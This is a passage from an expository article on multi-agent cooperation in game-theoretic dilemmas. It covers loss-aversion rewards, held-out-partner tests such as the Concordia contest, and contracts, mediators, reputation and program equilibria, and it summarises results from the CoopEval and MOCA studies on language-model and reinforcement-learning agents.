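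The researchers then reduced an agent's reward whenever the other agent had earned more over the last two rounds. They call this loss aversion, though it works like the envy term in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Suppose the rewards are 4 and 1, and the penalty is half the gap between the two-round totals. An agent that always gets the low reward then values it at 1 − 0.5 × (8 − 2) = −2. This is worse than the 0 it would get from repeated ties, so it has a reason to compete for the high reward. If the agents alternate, both earn 5 over any two rounds, so there is no penalty.

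With this change, the agents took turns sooner in both versions, and in many settings turn-taking was the only outcome. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla measured turn-taking with a fairness score, which divided the number of high rewards the less successful agent received by the number the other received. They set the score to 1, or perfectly fair, if neither agent ever got a high reward. Some pairs did tie forever, so a high score doesn't always mean that the agents benefited. Because the agents in each pair learned together, two agents from different pairs might still both try to go first, even if each had learned to alternate.

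### Tests with held-out partners

Melting Pot, the source of Commons Harvest and Clean Up, separates an environment's rules from the agents in it. Developers can train their agents in an environment, but Melting Pot then tests those agents with partners held out from training. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to language models in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

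In a "resident" test, most of the group uses the policy under test and the rest are outsiders. In Clean Up, this could show whether a group of cleaners can cope with a few agents that only eat apples. In a "visitor" test, only a minority of the group uses the policy under test. A visitor might join a group that cleans in shifts and have to work out when its turn comes. The scripted partners in the collective-risk game served a similar purpose.

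The choice of partners affects which policy looks best. The table below gives each policy's long-run payoff in the earlier game with the options Grab, Apart and Join. The conditional partner joins in the first round. After that, it joins if the other agent joined in the previous round and stays apart otherwise. The learner considers only the current round.

| Policy | Copy of itself | Always joins | Always grabs | Conditional partner |
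|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay apart | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always join | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Join conditionally | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Shortsighted learner | 2.5 on average | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The two joining policies score the same in self-play because they differ only against the grabber. The learner scores lower than both in self-play but highest against partners that always join. Against a mixture of unconditional and conditional joiners, the learner has the highest average score when more than two-thirds of the partners are unconditional. A ranking therefore depends partly on which partners the test designer assumes the agents will meet.

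### The Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues ran their contest in 2024 using Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text. Agents describe what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. The contest had five types of scenario.

| Scenario | Problem |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt |
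| Pub Coordination | Friends with different preferences choose where to meet, and a pub may be closed |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants negotiate prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers can strike for higher wages or keep working while others strike |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and need their villagers' support |

All the agents used Gemma 2 9B, a small language model. Contestants wrote the code around it, which could manage the agent's memory, do calculations and control what went into the prompts. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents after practising on public scenarios. The organisers tested these agents on 14 unseen scenarios with unfamiliar partners.

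Most scenarios rewarded an agent individually for finding mutual gains, though some included uncooperative partners. Smith and colleagues rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible in that scenario and 1 the highest. The average score was 0.426, and only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline. In the logs, agents also lost track of their goals or made selfish decisions, although Smith and colleagues relied on a language model to assess much of this behaviour.

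Several contestants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had tailored their code to those scenarios. Some failures also came from Gemma 2 producing irrelevant text. The contest used only this model, so its scores are a poor guide to what the much stronger models of 2026 can do.

In the final round, the top five agents and the baseline played with each other. The table shows their Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

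| Agent | Rating with the organisers' partners | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| Fluffy Agent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Super Agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

Megamind fell from first to last, below the baseline. Part of this drop could be noise, since only 26 points separated the top five before the final, and three other ranking methods put Megamind fourth in the final instead of sixth. All four methods ranked cgcal first. With the organisers' partners, its position had ranged from second to 13th, depending on how Smith and colleagues combined the results.

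## Contracts, mediators and reputation

Agents from different developers may share no conventions and may meet only once, but changing the rules of their interaction can still make cooperation worthwhile for each agent. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

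### Signing a contract

Suppose one agent proposes a contract under which whoever defects pays the other 1.5. The contract takes effect only if both sign it. It changes their payoffs but doesn't force either to cooperate.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 would work, because an agent gains 1 by defecting. An agent can expect 2 with the contract and 1 without it, so a selfish agent signs. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the same contract as its opening example, with every payoff lowered by 3.

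Someone has to observe what the agents did and make the defector pay. The payoffs must also be transferable, and some are not. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which is worth less to the recipient than to the owner.

### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that announces a plan in advance and then acts for any agent that delegates its decision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for the delegating agent if only one does.

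| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

An agent that delegates earns the same as it would by defecting if the other agent acts for itself, and 2 instead of 1 if the other agent delegates too. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating. Delegation requires no payments, but the agents have to trust the mediator to follow its plan, and the mediator must be able to act for them.

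If the mediator also cooperated for an agent that delegated alone, the other agent could get 3 by defecting, so delegating would no longer be a best response to delegating.

### Checking a partner's record

With a reputation system, agents meet new partners in each round but can look up how those partners behaved before. Suppose all agents start in good standing. Two agents in good standing cooperate, and in any other pairing both defect. An agent permanently loses its good standing if it defects against a partner in good standing.

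The agent gains 1 immediately from such a defection and loses 1 in every later round. If another round follows with probability δ, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is at least 1/2. The threshold is the same for permanent punishment by a fixed partner, but here the punishment comes from strangers, who need reliable records. An offender must also be unable to return under a new name.

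The records also need enough detail to distinguish punishment from unprovoked defection. Suppose A defects against B because B has lost its good standing. First-order records show only an agent's own past interactions, so C can see that A defected but not why. C may then punish A, which gives A a reason not to punish B in the first place. Higher-order records solve this by also showing what A's earlier partners had done before they met A, what those partners' partners had done, and so on.

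### Reading each other's code

Programs can also make cooperation conditional on each other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing an action. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

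The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies get 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching, even though the programs play only one round. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee and Howard showed this in the 1980s. But even adding a comment to one program's code makes both programs defect.

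*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) removes the need for identical code by using programs that search for mathematical proofs. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem guarantees that a suitable formal system can prove P if it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".

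*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies this to two FairBots, with P meaning "both cooperate". If a proof of P existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The formal system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove P, and both programs find a proof and cooperate. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects.

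A program can also simulate its partner, but two programs that simulate each other could run forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. If ε is 0.1 and two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations is ten programs long on average. The last program cooperates immediately, and all the others copy it. A player that always defected against this program would get only 1.2 on average, instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. With three players the method can fail, because each program simulates two others. At ε = 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so their number can grow without limit.

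All these programs need access to the code that will actually run. For a language model, that would include billions of numbers, and it is hard to prove anything about the model's behaviour from them.

| Arrangement | Why defection stops paying | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The payment exceeds the gain from defecting | Observable actions, enforcement, transferable payoffs |
| Mediator | An agent gets the mediator's cooperation only by delegating | A trusted third party that can act for the agents |
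| Reputation | Later partners defect | Reliable records, lasting identities, a good chance of further rounds |
| Readable code | The other program defects in response | Access to the code that will run |

### The CoopEval experiments

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in *CoopEval*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They did not test readable code.

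The study used four dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to give $4 to a partner whose business quadruples its investments. At the same time, the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Unlike a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the investor does better by cooperating if the partner will share. But the partner always gains by keeping the money, so a rational investor expects this and doesn't invest.

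The six model configurations were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues prompted each agent to maximise its own total points and labelled the actions with neutral codes such as A0 and A1. They tested every pairing of models, and every group of three in the public goods game, running each combination three times for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

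With repetition and reputation, the agents could see the last three rounds, and the prompts gave an 80% chance of another round. To keep the length of games from varying at random, the researchers actually ran 15 rounds each time and gave later rounds less weight in the average. With mediators and contracts, each agent proposed one, then voted for all the proposals it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each agent then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator, or whether to sign the winning contract.

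The table shows normalised welfare, where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. The figures for individual games are rescaled from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Rules | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
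| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, first-order | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | n/a |
| Reputation, higher-order | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | n/a |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts had the highest average, mainly because of the public goods game, but the best mechanism depended on the game. Contracts were barely ahead of mediators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition did better than either in the trust game. The researchers also ran a stag hunt, where the agents' interests are closer. First-order reputation raised the average payoff there from 3.67 to 4.96, while contracts raised it only to 4.33.

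Averaged over the four dilemmas, all six model configurations earned more with contracts, mediators, repetition or first-order reputation than with no mechanism. This is encouraging, since a high average across models doesn't show that every model gained. But higher-order reputation left Gemini 3 Flash run without reasoning slightly worse off.

The clearest exception with contracts was Claude in the public goods game. Its average payoff fell from 1.04 to 0.85, less than it would have got if everyone had defected. But the reported margin of error was 0.62, larger than the difference between universal defection and universal cooperation. Three runs per combination are too few to measure such cases, especially since one badly designed contract can determine the result of a run. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this and base their conclusions on results combined across many pairings.

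### Good proposals and unused ones

The agents voted on the proposals, so each group needed only one good one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. Cooperating was at least as good as any other action, whatever the other agents did, under 94% of the proposed contracts in the public goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

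Mediators did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. In some cases, GPT-4o correctly identified one action as always best but still chose at random to be unpredictable. Agents that had signed a contract faced a simpler decision, because they only had to choose the action with the higher payoff.

Reputation gave the agents a less obvious reason to cooperate. In the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet, so a good record did little to encourage cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected.

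Agents cooperated less with higher-order records than with first-order records, even though the extra information should make justified punishment easier to recognise. A higher chance of further rounds didn't help either, although in theory it makes a good reputation more valuable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with first-order records, raising the continuation probability from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered normalised welfare from 0.54 to 0.32. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories poorly, but this would not explain the effect of the continuation probability.

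### Selection for higher payoffs

The last column of the results table comes from a simulation of what might happen if users switched to models that earned more. The simulation starts with equal shares of the six configurations. At each of 1,000 steps, it multiplies each share by e^(0.1 × payoff), where payoff is the model's average payoff against the current population, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. The researchers did not calculate this for reputation, because partners changed every round and there was no fixed table of payoffs for each pairing.

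Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection removed the more cooperative models and welfare fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, welfare rose to almost 1, because models that cooperated reliably earned more with each other. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff but ended with the second-lowest as the population changed.

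No model learned anything in this process. The high scores come from populations where unreliable models have become rare, so they are a poor guide to how a new mixture of models would behave. The simulation also didn't include agents designed to exploit the survivors, and Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with more specialised agents to future work.

### Why bad equilibria remain

The researchers also proved a theorem that covers all four kinds of mechanism. It applies to any game that has a Nash equilibrium s* and another combination of actions, a, that gives every player more. With mediators or contracts, the players can get the payoffs of a in a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium without empty threats because each player's strategy is still a best response after someone deviates. Repetition and higher-order reputation also make this possible if the continuation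 probability is high enough. For first-order reputation, the researchers proved only that a Nash equilibrium exists, so its threats may be empty.

In each proof, the players follow a, falling back on s* if anyone deviates, much as in the folk theorem for repeated games. For contracts, they all propose and sign an agreement under which each player receives a large payment from every other player if it does its part in a. If everyone does their part, the payments cancel out.

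The theorem does not rule out other equilibria, and universal defection is still one under all the mechanisms. If each agent expects the other to reject every contract and defect, signing alone has no effect, and defecting remains the best response. Delegating alone doesn't help either, because the mediator then defects. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict whether agents will escape universal defection.

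### One-shot defection and habitual contribution

Without a mechanism, every model in *CoopEval* except GPT-4o nearly always defected. In the collective-risk game, however, four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed to the pool even when there was no risk to prevent. One likely reason is the goal in the prompt. *CoopEval* told agents to maximise their own points, while the original prompt in the collective-risk game stated no goal for the player and required the group to reach the target. Adding a selfish goal to a neutrally worded prompt cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contributions at zero risk from 18.0 units to 0.3, and had a similar effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

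The games also have different incentives. When the risk is high, contributing can protect a player's own money, whereas cooperating in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma always earns the player less than defecting would. This can't explain why models contribute at zero risk, but the collective-risk game also has a target that points to an obvious equal share, which the Prisoner's Dilemma lacks. Huynh and colleagues suggest that this target may explain the contributions, and that training may also encourage models to contribute their share unless told otherwise.

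No model took part in both experiments, so differences between models matter too. A stated goal had almost no effect on Grok 4.20, and GPT-4o often cooperated in *CoopEval* despite its instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk even without a stated goal. In the memory experiments by Liu and colleagues, several older models were told to maximise their own payoff but still cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they had no history and didn't have to reason first. In *CoopEval*, however, Gemini 3 Flash defected even when it didn't reason first.

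The stated goal is therefore the best-supported explanation, though an incomplete one. Running the same models in both games, with and without a goal, would separate these effects.

### Contracts between reinforcement learners

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with agents that had to learn what each contract was worth. One agent proposed a contract, which took effect only if all the agents accepted it. The designers fixed the contract's form, so the proposer chose only a number. In Cleanup, for example, the number was a payment of up to 0.2, funded by the other agents, for each piece of waste an agent removed. In Harvest, it was a charge of up to 10 for picking an apple where few others were growing.

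Learning to use contracts is hard because an agent can't judge a proposal until it knows how everyone will behave under it. The training method MOCA has two stages. In the first, the agents learn to act under randomly chosen contracts. The second freezes this behaviour and trains the agents to propose, accept and reject contracts.

The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs for each setting. They compared contracts with three alternatives: separate learning, separate learning in which agents could give each other rewards as gifts, and a single program that controlled all the agents to maximise their total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts led to the highest possible total reward at every group size, while separate learners ended up defecting, with or without gifts. Gifts don't solve the dilemma because an agent that has already benefited from cooperation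 has no selfish reason to give anything in return.

In Cleanup and Harvest, MOCA did at least as well as the single controlling program, except in Harvest with two agents. Those two had enough room to avoid each other, so they had little need for a contract and separate learning worked best. Ordinary training with contracts was less successful in Cleanup with four or eight agents, but it did better than MOCA in the public goods game.

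Another environment, Emergency Merge, shows why payments can be necessary. An ambulance loses 100 for every time step it spends on the road, and each car ahead of it loses 1. Suppose three cars could save the ambulance five steps by each waiting five steps longer. The ambulance would gain 500, but each car would lose 5, so the cars have no selfish reason to wait. If the ambulance pays each car 6, all four gain. Without payments, a mediator could not give the cars a reason to agree.

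The language models in *CoopEval* could set a payment for every action and understand these payments without training, which gave them more freedom to design contracts but also to make mistakes. Both experiments enforced contracts by changing the agents' payoffs automatically, so neither tested what happens when an agent refuses to pay.

### Who gets the gain

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a stronger result than the theorem in *CoopEval*. If one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total payoff, but the proposer gets the entire gain.

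In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the proposer could add a fee for signing. The other agent gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it, so it is willing to pay up to 1. At the maximum fee, the proposer ends up with 3 and the other agent with 1, the same as under mutual defection. This is a Pareto improvement but not a joint gain, because only the proposer benefits. As with extortion, an agent that reliably refused poor offers might get a better one.

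Letting several agents propose contracts seems fairer, but it no longer guarantees the highest total reward. An agent may steer the game towards situations where it would get more by rejecting the other's proposal, even if this lowers the total. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of payments instead, but warn that this may also reduce the total.

The contracts in *CoopEval* limited unfairness in a different way. They had no signing fee, and the same payments applied to every player. If both players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, these payments cancel out and each gets a payoff of 2, regardless of who wrote the contract.

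The outcome can still be very unequal if a player makes a mistake. One contract in the benchmark's sample prompts gives a player 18 points for one action and deducts 3 for the other. If the first action is cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that defects alone ends up with −18 and its partner gets 21. Such payments may help explain why Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56.

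### Promises that nobody has to accept

In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, published 2005), Jackson and Wilkie studied what happens when each player can make binding promises without the other's consent. They found that such promises don't always lead to an efficient outcome, even if the players have full information and making promises costs nothing, because each player designs its promises to raise its own payoff rather than the players' combined payoff.

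Their opening example is a public goods game in which each of two players decides whether to contribute.

| | Other contributes | Other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Withhold** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises to pay the other player 2 for contributing. Contributing then leaves neither player worse off than withholding, whatever the other does. If both contribute, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. But the first player can do better by replacing its promise with two others: to pay 1.1 if it withholds and the second player contributes, and to pay 4 if it contributes itself. The first player will now withhold, because it would have to pay 4 if it contributed. The second player then gets 0.1 by contributing alone and 0 by withholding, so it contributes. The first player gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 instead of 2.

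The second player can't prevent this by making cleverer promises, because the first could promise to return whatever the second offers. Either player could therefore get almost 3 by changing its promises, but together they can get at most 4, so no fixed pair of promises that leads both to contribute is stable.

Tewolde and colleagues cite this work as showing that unilateral promises don't achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument depends on the payoffs, though. In the version used so far, a player that defected while paying its partner to cooperate would keep at most 2 of its 3 points, no more than it gets from mutual cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie also found that promises lead to efficient outcomes in some games, and that the results differ for groups of three or more.

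*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that, in two-player games, taking turns to make promises can support some efficient outcomes that simultaneous promises can't. Requiring consent is a more direct remedy, because the second player could then refuse to sign the first player's two new promises. The contracts in *CoopEval* required everyone's consent, and they could not contain such one-sided promises because their payments applied to all players alike.
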